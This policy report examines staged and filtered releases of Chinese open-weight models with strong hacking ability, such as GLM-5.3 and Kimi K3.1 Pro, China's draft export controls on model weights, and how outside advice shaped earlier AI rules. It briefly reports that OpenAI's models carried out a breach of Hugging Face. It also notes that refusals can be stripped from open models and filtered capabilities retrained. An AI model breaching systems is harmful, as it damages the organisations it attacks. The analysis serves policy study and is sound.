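It is much harder to establish what Zhipu did during the delay. The *GLM-5.3* model card, published with the weights on Hugging Face, describes the capability tests in detail, down to which websites the model could reach. It contains no safeguard tests and no findings from the security partners. Neither the card nor the product page explains what Zhipu changed after 14 August, or whether it changed the weights at all. The public therefore cannot tell whether the partners' work was thorough.

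The public outside assessments came after Zhipu released the weights. CAISI published one on 17 September, and Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. The Anthropic report concluded that the safeguards were too weak to limit misuse meaningfully. As a competitor, Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, Zhipu's two weeks of work on the safeguards achieved little.

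The delay may have helped defenders more. Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, along with the model, and offered scans to maintainers of open-source projects. But two weeks is a short head start. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and users then need time to install the fix. Anthropic gave defenders longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

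There is also a good argument for letting more defenders have such models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. A small hospital or a volunteer software project may not qualify for a vetted programme. But three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. He too works for a competitor, and his company's models had carried out the Hugging Face breach.

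### Kimi K3 and Moonshot's cyber curbs

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights arrived as promised and that the licence was restrictive. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights fourteen days after launch, or eleven if noze's date is right. Dataconomy reports that Zhipu had also given GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, before its full open-weight release. It therefore seems ordinary for developers to offer an open-weight model as a paid service for a short period before releasing the weights, and the length of Zhipu's delay is not in itself evidence of unusual caution.

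The public learned more about Kimi K3's risks before its weights came out than about GLM-5.3's. Moonshot followed an ordinary launch schedule for K3, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of its cyber abilities four days before the weights appeared. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights specifically for safety and deserves credit for warning people about its own model, but no comparable assessment came out during the delay.

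Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as a service on 23 October. It removed material on hacking from two stages of the model's development but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, in which a developer continues training a model on selected text. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

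Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. K3.1 Pro therefore failed on twice as many problems, but it still solved most of them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, and nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results.

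Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro appears to meet this standard. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, according to a table reproduced by IT之家, against 83.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But even after the filtering, it scored much higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which got 54.4 and which Zhipu, ten weeks earlier, had considered risky enough to delay.

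The standard is therefore a weak limit, because it lets open models become more dangerous each time the best closed models improve. It also compares K3.1 Pro with models that many attackers cannot fully use, since OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable cyber models. Attackers without that access are limited to the best open model, and K3.1 Pro may have considerably increased what they can do. How much depends on the test. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, for example, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7, higher than K3.1 Pro.

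Moonshot announced the curbs about a week after MOFCOM proposed controls on exports of some AI hacking technology. The work on the training data must have started earlier, so the draft controls cannot have prompted it, although Moonshot may have expected such rules. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, during the comment period. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

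### What still works once the weights are public

| Choice | Example | Effect after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | GLM-5.3 | The protection ends, but any flaws that defenders fixed in time stay fixed |
| Vetted access | Zhipu's security partners | None, because anyone can download the model |
| Filtered training data | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Continues, but retraining can restore some of the missing ability |
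| Smaller open version | Alibaba's open Qwen models | Protects the larger model only while its weights stay private |
| Licence terms | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | Companies that respect contracts will comply; criminals will not |
| No release | Doubao | Not applicable; the developer keeps control unless someone steals the weights |

Filtered training data is the only technical measure in the table that stays with the model after publication, but further training could undo much of its effect. Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score with GLM-5.3, without changing the base model. A well-funded group could try the same with K3.1 Pro, though it would need far more equipment than removing refusals requires, as well as suitable training tasks and people who know how to build them. Filtering therefore makes misuse more expensive, especially for small groups, but does not rule it out.

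Filtering also has a drawback for honest users. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that has learned less about finding flaws will be less useful for that work. Vetted access avoids this problem by giving the full ability only to defenders, but the developer must keep those weights private.

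Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 includes an unusual safety condition. According to noze, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, but it requires some large companies to pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use. This applies to companies that sell access to the model as a service and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review covers. Products that build the model into particular features are exempt.

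A serious review of very large cloud companies could make their hosting services safer. These companies are not the most likely attackers, but they can monitor customers and keep filters in place, and many people who cannot run a model of this size will rely on a host. The review would not affect smaller hosts or private copies, and it also gives Zhipu some control over its largest potential competitors in hosting.

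A smaller open version limits risk only if the developer keeps the larger model closed. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 Flash under the ordinary MIT licence, apparently before it had published the larger model's weights, but it then published those too. Its GLM-5.3 page gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it is an assumption that the smaller model is less risky. Flash also needs less hardware, so more people can run it.

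A developer has the most control over a model while its weights stay private, but the public benefit of withholding them may be brief. If a rival publishes a similar model a few months later, attackers can use that one, and the cautious company has lost users. This makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain and gives developers a good reason to want a common rule.

### Is staged release becoming a norm?

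Staged release is older than Chinese open-weight models. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Some researchers dismissed the caution as publicity. Most later open-weight models had no similar process.

*Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. Only Zhipu appears to have publicly delayed releasing weights because of cyber risk, and it has done so once. If Moonshot's filtering also counts, two of the seven have changed an open release because of cyber risk. Developers more often offer a model as a service before publishing its weights, but this is a safety measure only if somebody tests the model during the interval and a bad result could change or stop the release.

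Neither Chinese law nor the AIIA commitments require developers to release weights in stages. The clearest expectation that they do so comes from Concordia AI's November framework, but Zhipu helped write it, so it is weak evidence that the rest of the industry agrees. No regulator or other developer is known to penalize a company that publishes everything on the first day.

Some evidence suggests that Zhipu's delay was marketing, though it may also have been caution. KrASIA describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for the company. Warning that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately also advertises its ability, and Zhipu issued its warning alongside a new scanning service. The company lost little by waiting, since it could already sell access. But Axios notes that Zhipu openly acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication,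 an admission unlikely to help sell a security product.

The timetable is a better reason for doubt. Before it had finished the extra safety tests, Zhipu announced roughly when it would publish the weights. Neither its product page nor its model card mentions any test result that would have made it delay the release.

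## How did Beijing come to propose export controls on model weights, and what would they do?

Zhipu did not need permission to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By then, officials had been discussing for about two months whether people abroad should have unrestricted access to China's best models. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, led these talks, and on 16 October it published a draft that would make some model weights subject to export licensing. The draft has a generous exception for open-source releases, so MOFCOM may block few of them, but developers would have to tell officials before a release.

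### From closed meetings to a public draft

The talks started in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) led them, the state planning agency (NDRC) was involved, and the companies taking part included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The talks covered limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. When Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July, officials had not yet decided anything. The options in circulation, which included Chen Bing's three tiers, ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

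MOFCOM already had a suitable instrument in the catalogue of controlled technologies that it and the science ministry, MOST, have kept since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. Past additions reflected China's industrial strengths and its disputes with Washington. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing. The introduction to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the battery addition as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in that field.

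Meta's deal to buy Manus showed why MOFCOM might want AI in the catalogue. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta signed the deal in December 2025. After a review by MOFCOM and a security review led by the NDRC, the Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse it. ChinaTalk (2026) points out that under the October draft a similar sale would need an export licence, so officials would not have to rely on their powers over investment. Moving the company's headquarters abroad would not remove the licence requirement.

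MOFCOM could also copy from an American precedent. In January 2025 the United States issued its AI diffusion rule, which put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but not on published weights. Washington rescinded the rule that May. In the same month the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT institute and CnAISDA member, translated the main parts as *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) and said it hoped the text would help Chinese government departments. The translation is on a MOFCOM server. MOFCOM's draft uses the same computing threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and the ministry says it consulted international practice. It is rare to find both an institute's paper on a ministry's server and a matching number in the ministry's draft. But officials could have found the number without the translation, because it had already appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden and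 is also in a Californian law.

On 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping endorsed both open source and controllability in his speech at the World AI Conference. Officials could cite the speech to support either free release or restriction. Foreign analysts disagreed about where policy was heading. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, thought Beijing was converging on tiered governance, while Webster saw no decision to restrict open weights.

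The October draft gave both sides some support. MOFCOM described the draft's exemptions as an example of "graded and classified" management, which is close to the scholars' language of tiers. But the draft also offered almost automatic approval for open-source releases, which fits Webster's reading. Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, later reported that officials had started preparing the revision in the first half of 2026, so they were already working on a rule while analysts were still debating whether there would be one.

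### What is a proposal and what is already in force

MOFCOM and MOST issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The announcement also created a registration duty, which took effect the same day.

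| | Revised catalogue | Interim registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, open for comment from 16 October to 15 November 2026 | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| What it means for exporters | No exports of 14 technologies; a licence for the other 26 | Register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 |
| Stated purpose | Prevent misuse, loss of control and improper spread | Learn what companies export and guard against potential risks |
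| End date | None, though MOFCOM can revise the entries | The day the revised catalogue takes effect |

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which MOFCOM required registration while the entries were still in draft. Companies have to work out for themselves whether a technology falls under an entry. They must also register exports they had started but not finished by 16 October.

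Four kinds of transaction count as exports for this purpose: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, authorising people abroad to use it, passing control of the technology's Chinese owner to a foreign entity, and anything else MOFCOM specifies later. Publishing weights fits the second category best, because an open licence authorises anyone in the world to use the model. JT&N gives licensing model weights as an example of this category.

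The paperwork suits a sale better than a public download. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), exporters must describe themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. A developer that posts a file on Hugging Face has no particular recipient or destination and charges nothing. The form has a field for exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to open-source releases and to code that companies in the same group share with each other.

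This is a substantial change from the CAC's rules for developers that only publish weights. If their model meets one of MOFCOM's descriptions, they now have to tell a ministry before publishing the weights. However, the accounts of the form don't mention any questions about dangerous capabilities or safety tests.

### Three tests for large models

The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models. It includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. MOFCOM would restrict this technology if the model meets any of the following tests:

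- training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model is at the "global leading level", which means the world's top ten on some measure

A model that meets any one of the three tests would be controlled, though press accounts differ on this. The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, described controls on models trained on "important data" and containing at least 2 trillion parameters, as if a model had to meet both conditions. But the law firm JT&N calls the three tests alternatives, and *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, joins them with "or" and lists training on important data as a separate ground for control. ChinaTalk also reads the annex this way. These three sources are more reliable on this point because they set out the entries one by one.

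No Chinese model is known to meet the computing test. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. A common approximation shows how far away the threshold is. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Most large Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network is active at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens:

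10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

By the same formula, 2×10²⁵ operations would be enough to train it on about 35 trillion tokens.

The parameter test has more effect because it counts every parameter in the network. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It considers total size a much better indicator than training operations of which Chinese models are at the frontier, but notes that developers choose the size. A company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and train the model for longer, which might make it more capable than a larger model that needs a licence.

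The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. MOFCOM refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, but doesn't name any. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, training efficiency and safety. Rankings often differ, and a place in the top ten on one narrow measure could be enough. A cheap model of middling ability could qualify because many people use it. On a literal reading, a model could also qualify by ranking among the ten safest in the world.

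Akin reports that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export. It could therefore miss a model whose weights are published on the day it is announced, because the model may have no public ranking yet. A more cautious developer that first offers its model as a service, as Moonshot and Zhipu did, gives testers time to rank it before the weights come out, and the test could then cover it.

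### Controls based on data and hacking ability

Other entries could apply to a model that meets none of the three tests. For models offered as services, MOFCOM would prohibit exports of those trained on China's "core data", the most tightly protected class of data in Chinese law. It would restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a broader class that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. JT&N stresses that the controls can apply even if the data stays in China and a company sends abroad only the weights of a model trained there on important data.

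There are two exceptions for important data. The first applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used, the important data did not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If regulators count in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data, equal to 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The limit on quantity is therefore fairly loose for the largest models, but the other conditions could be harder to prove.

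The cyber entries are closest to the frontier risks that research bodies have studied. MOFCOM would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would only restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and only above specified benchmark scores. This distinction allows for defenders' need to find flaws too, and answers part of the objection to Huang Li's negative list.

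It is less clear whether either cyber entry covers a general model that is very good at hacking. A company that sells a dedicated malware generator obviously exports that technology, but one that publishes a general coding model may be exporting the same ability without having built a separate tool. Officials could apply the entries to any model with that ability, or only to specialised systems.

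### How much the exceptions leave

MOFCOM explained the exceptions in a Q&A, which IT之家 republished. The ministry's basic test is whether a restricted technology moves abroad from China. Someone in Brazil who types a question into a Chinese chatbot receives an answer but not the model, so this is not a technology export. The table shows how MOFCOM proposes to treat a restricted large model.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
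|---|---|
| App, website, online software or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Full model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | Controlled, with an ordinary licence |
| First open-source release | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic licence |
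| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The last two rows apply in sequence. Before a release, the weights are private, so publishing them is an export that needs a licence. MOFCOM says the automatic licence would in effect let exports go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply, and people can copy them across borders without further permission.

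This exclusion covers only what the developer has published. An engineer who sent a foreign partner unpublished training code, data-processing methods or earlier checkpoints could still need a licence. MOFCOM's word for open source, *kaiyuan*, is ambiguous, but state media used it for the releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax in October, which suggests that officials count models as open source even when their training data stays private.

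JT&N warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the controls just because it runs on a device. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight version", and a small model made from a larger one may contain different technology. The firm also warns that interface access does not cover everything a supplier might send with it, such as controlled technical documents.

According to Akin, the automatic licence would apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, while the exclusion for public technology would apply to all the AI entries. MOFCOM could forbid a developer to publish a prohibited system, but if someone published it anyway, the system might then qualify for the exclusion. Officials would presumably refuse to recognise an unlawful release, but the summaries of the draft don't address this. Their decision would make little practical difference to people abroad, because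 they would already have the file.

### Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3

The three best-known models in the debate would get different results, partly for reasons that have little to do with danger.

| Model | Parameters | 10²⁶ operations? | 2 trillion parameters? | Top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No, on current estimates | Yes | Not needed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No, on current estimates | No | Possible, depending on the ranking |
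| GLM-5.3 | About 750 billion | No, on current estimates | No | Possible, depending on the ranking |

Kimi K3 clearly meets the size test. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, so the exclusion for public technology should cover them even if MOFCOM adopts the draft unchanged. The same applies to the published weights of the other two models. The draft would therefore mainly affect the next generation of models.

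The most awkward case is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Zhipu, delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. It is about a quarter of Kimi K3's size and would not meet either the size test or the computing test. Zhipu's reported scores on finding software flaws could put it in the top ten for a specialised skill, and the separate entry on vulnerability discovery might also cover it. If neither applied, Zhipu could publish a similar model without registering, while a company with a larger but less dangerous model would have to report it.

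DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the size limit, and its successor may cross it. ChinaTalk expects the next models from several developers whose current models are near 1 trillion parameters to cross it too. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. A threshold that covered four models in October 2026 could soon cover most leading models. Companies therefore have a reason to publish large models before the final rule, as ChinaTalk notes, although the automatic licence makes waiting less of a disadvantage.

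Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November was an early test of the registration requirement. The model also has 2.8 trillion parameters, and registration was already compulsory, so on a plain reading Moonshot had to register before releasing the weights. The state-media report on the first registrations, published almost two weeks earlier, named only DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### The first registrations

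The first known registrations came within a week. Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and licensing them abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval in its headline, but the post it quotes describes a registration. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that state media did not identify the model versions, the destination countries or any individual authorisation.

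MiniMax said it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of "some recent and forthcoming models", according to a Reuters report in Zaobao, *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. It is less clear why MiniMax would register the recent models than the forthcoming ones, because MOFCOM proposes to exclude technology that is already public. MiniMax may have treated licensing the recent models abroad as an unfinished export. JT&N also advises companies not to rely on the draft's exemptions before the final catalogue takes effect.

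DeepSeek's registration is harder to explain by the size test alone, since ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters. The company may have expected a top-ten ranking, been preparing a larger model, or registered under another entry, such as the one on AI agents. It may also have registered as a precaution. If other companies do the same, MOFCOM will collect information on many more models than its thresholds cover.

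The check appears to have been light, because it would be difficult to retrain a model for harmful tasks and measure the result thoroughly in six days, though officials could have spoken to the companies beforehand. The published accounts don't indicate that either company had to submit such tests. The registrations show that open release can continue for now under the interim system, which was also the message of the state-media post.

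### Reactions and the wait for a final text

MOFCOM says that before it published the draft, it, MOST and the ministries responsible for the industries asked research institutes and trade bodies to assess the proposal and listened to the main companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, said some of the draft's AI entries had changed since a version written a few months earlier. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports their view that the public draft reflected several of the companies' concerns. They did not say which ones, and their remarks came through Yuyuan Tantian, which was defending the policy.

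Commentators disagreed about the draft's purpose. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, a report by the state newspaper Global Times, described a routine update to protect national security and keep core technologies from flowing abroad. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagreed that it was routine, telling Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries in which China has a growing lead. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, welcomed the change for much the same reason, describing the listed technologies as family assets that the country now had to guard.

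The formal comments are harder to trace. MOFCOM asked people to send their views on the technologies, thresholds and exemptions to its security and control bureau by email, fax or post. A developer could therefore ask privately for a higher parameter limit or a named ranking body.

The comment period closed on 15 November with the catalogue still in draft. Akin and JT&N published articles over the following five days that also describe the catalogue as a proposal, though both firms based them on the October texts. The registration duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

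That could take about a year. MOFCOM published an earlier draft of the catalogue at the end of 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. According to Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024), the ministry narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry. If the process takes as long this time, registration would stay in place until late 2027, although MOFCOM has a reason to finish sooner because AI is developing quickly.

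### Safety or technological advantage?

MOFCOM puts safety first in its explanation. It warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, and says export restrictions will help keep AI under human control. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery fit this purpose, as does one of the biomedical entries, a ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous through genetic changes or repeated laboratory growth.

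Many of the other AI entries protect technology or state security. They cover the design of AI and memory chips, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and ethnic minority languages. Restrictions on software that detects AI-generated images or video could make people abroad less safe, since they need such tools against fraud and disinformation. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models mainly as intellectual property protection, though it notes that Xi has described such protection as part of national security. Chinese officials may therefore see less conflict between the two aims than foreign analysts do.

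MOFCOM's rule for removing technologies from the catalogue is a better guide to the catalogue's purpose than the ministry's general statements. It promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear. The top-ten test has the same weakness. Concordia AI and Zhipu's framework for open weights partly supports both rules, because it also compares a model with what is already available. But it also includes direct tests of what the model could do, which MOFCOM's main entry for large models lacks.

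The treatment of open releases doesn't serve safety or protect China's technological lead well. A developer would need an ordinary licence to send restricted weights to a single hospital abroad, but could get an automatic licence to give the same weights to everyone, even though the hospital poses less of a threat to both goals. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese models popular abroad, as Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei recommended in June, while stopping foreign companies from quietly buying the technology behind them. MOFCOM also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for capacity building and technology sharing, but does not mention how well those countries could defend themselves against misuse.

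Export controls would also not address risks inside China. A criminal in Shenzhen could download a powerful model from a Chinese website without any export taking place. Only conditions on publishing a model, regardless of where its users are, would cover that case.

MOFCOM could still turn the automatic licence into a safety check. For example, it could require developers to submit results from tests of a model with its safeguards removed, and reserve the right to send worrying cases for a full review. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details of how the simplified procedures will work. If the final procedures require only the exporter's name and the intended use, officials will know that a powerful model is about to become public but not how dangerous it is.

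## How much does outside advice change the final rules?

The two lawyers who thought that MOFCOM's draft export controls reflected companies' concerns did not say which ones, so nobody outside the talks can check the claim. A convincing claim of influence would need four kinds of evidence:

- The proposal is older than the rule, and preferably older than the first official draft.
- The person or organisation behind it had a way to reach the drafters, such as a seat in an expert group, a commissioned study or a public consultation.
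- The rule matches the proposal in its wording or in some unusual detail.
- Nothing else explains the match as well, such as a foreign law that both sides had read or a ministry's own aims.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The computing threshold in MOFCOM's draft does not meet it because the threshold could have come from several sources. A proposal that fails one of these conditions may still have had an effect, perhaps through an unrecorded private conversation.

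### How advice reaches the drafters

The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less expertise in the technology and law of AI, so it consults widely. More than 100 experts may contribute to a single regulation, according to Sheehan. Some offer general ideas, while others draft parts of the text. The choice of experts depends partly on which CAC bureau is in charge, so a scholar with good access to the drafters of one regulation may have no access to the drafters of the next. The CAC's legal bureau appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, while a cybersecurity bureau appears to have drafted the first version of the generative AI measures.

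For the two earlier regulations, the bureau first sent its text to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then published a draft for comment and sent a revised version to the ministries again. Advisers who help with the first text can affect choices that officials settle before the public sees a draft. Comparing the published draft with the final rule misses this early influence and shows only what changed later, when ministries were also asking for changes.

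The CAC also commissions advice. In early 2019 it asked AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. It focused on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and detecting illegal content. It drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms and asked companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes. Regulators had been disciplining companies over news algorithms since 2017, so the committee probably had more influence on how officials regulated than on whether they did.

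### Deep synthesis, delivery riders and the algorithm registry

Tencent's term "deep synthesis" is the closest match in wording between outside advice and the rules. The company's research institute proposed it in a May 2020 report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific. Sheehan found no earlier use of the term in China's state media. The Party's Central Committee was still asking for rules on deepfakes that December, but in January 2022 the CAC put "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft regulation.

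The term can be traced to Tencent, but how it reached the drafters "remains a mystery", in Sheehan's words. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up once others were using it.

It is less clear what Tencent gained. Its report described many kinds of AI-generated media besides face swaps to show how useful the technology could be. The CAC's definition was just as broad and included AI-generated text and image editing. Sheehan thinks the report may have partly backfired by widening the rule, although regulators may have planned a broad scope anyway. Tencent had also warned governments against regulating in a hurry. Tencent evidently changed the rule's name, but it did not stop the CAC from regulating the technology.

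The protections for delivery riders pass more of the tests. The magazine *Renwu* published a story on riders in September 2020, eleven months before the CAC's draft on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the story and the public anger it caused were the reason for Article 20, which protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Workers' rights are not obviously connected to the CAC's usual concerns, so the CAC's own aims don't explain Article 20 well.

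In July 2021, the month before the draft came out, the State Council issued a statement on platform workers, and seven agencies, including the CAC, issued guidance on delivery riders. So the CAC may have been following the State Council when it wrote Article 20. But the problems covered in the guidance were ones the article had already described, so the guidance looks like a step between the article and Article 20 rather than a separate cause.

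The journalists and sociologists succeeded with a cause that suited Xi's campaign for "common prosperity". Officials took up the complaint but did not accept the riders' own organisations as a source of advice, and police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes.

Another clause in the same regulation shows how outsiders could be given too much credit. Between the draft and the final text, the CAC added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which had joined as a co-signatory, probably asked for the clause. It enforces competition law and was then pursuing large internet platforms. If an economist had recommended such a ban that autumn, the 

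clause could have looked like a result of that advice, even though the regulator probably wanted it anyway.

The algorithm registry has several plausible origins. The legal academic Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. But Chinese agencies have long kept registers of many kinds, from websites to building projects, and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019. It might well have created an algorithm registry without either suggestion.

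### The generative AI measures, clause by clause

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is an English version of the draft. The final version followed on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress. The table compares the clauses that mattered most to developers.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
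|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality (Art. 7) |
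| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model or use similar methods within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop, remove, correct and report; no three-month deadline (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| User profiling | Banned, unless other laws provide otherwise (Art. 11) | No ban |
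| Penalties | Where no other law applied, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases (Art. 20) | Suspension, but no separate fine (Art. 21) |

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, write that several changes to the draft "appear attributable" to industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes attached to bodies such as MIIT. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, say that the final measures were "substantially revised based on public feedback". The consultation gave these critics a clear way to seek changes, but Sun and Zeng do not say which of them asked for which change, so evidence of their influence has to come from the clauses themselves.

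The changes on accuracy are the easiest to explain, because no provider could have met the original requirement. Someone with technical knowledge probably had to explain the problem to the CAC. Sheehan cites a report of a meeting about recommendation algorithms at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors because officials understood so little of the technical detail. But an engineer at an MIIT institute could have explained the problem as well as one at Baidu. So the evidence for technical advice in general is stronger than for lobbying by any particular company.

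The change in scope is smaller than it first appears. The words "to the public" were already in the draft, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls them an important addition. The draft's Chinese wording could mean that the rules covered all research and development, or only work that led to a public service. The exemption in the final version removed this ambiguity.

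Sun and Zeng had raised a similar question in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), asking whether a service licensed to one company for internal use would count as public. They published that post on 23 June, a month after the CAC approved the final version internally, so it is unlikely to have prompted the exemption. Other people may have raised the point earlier.

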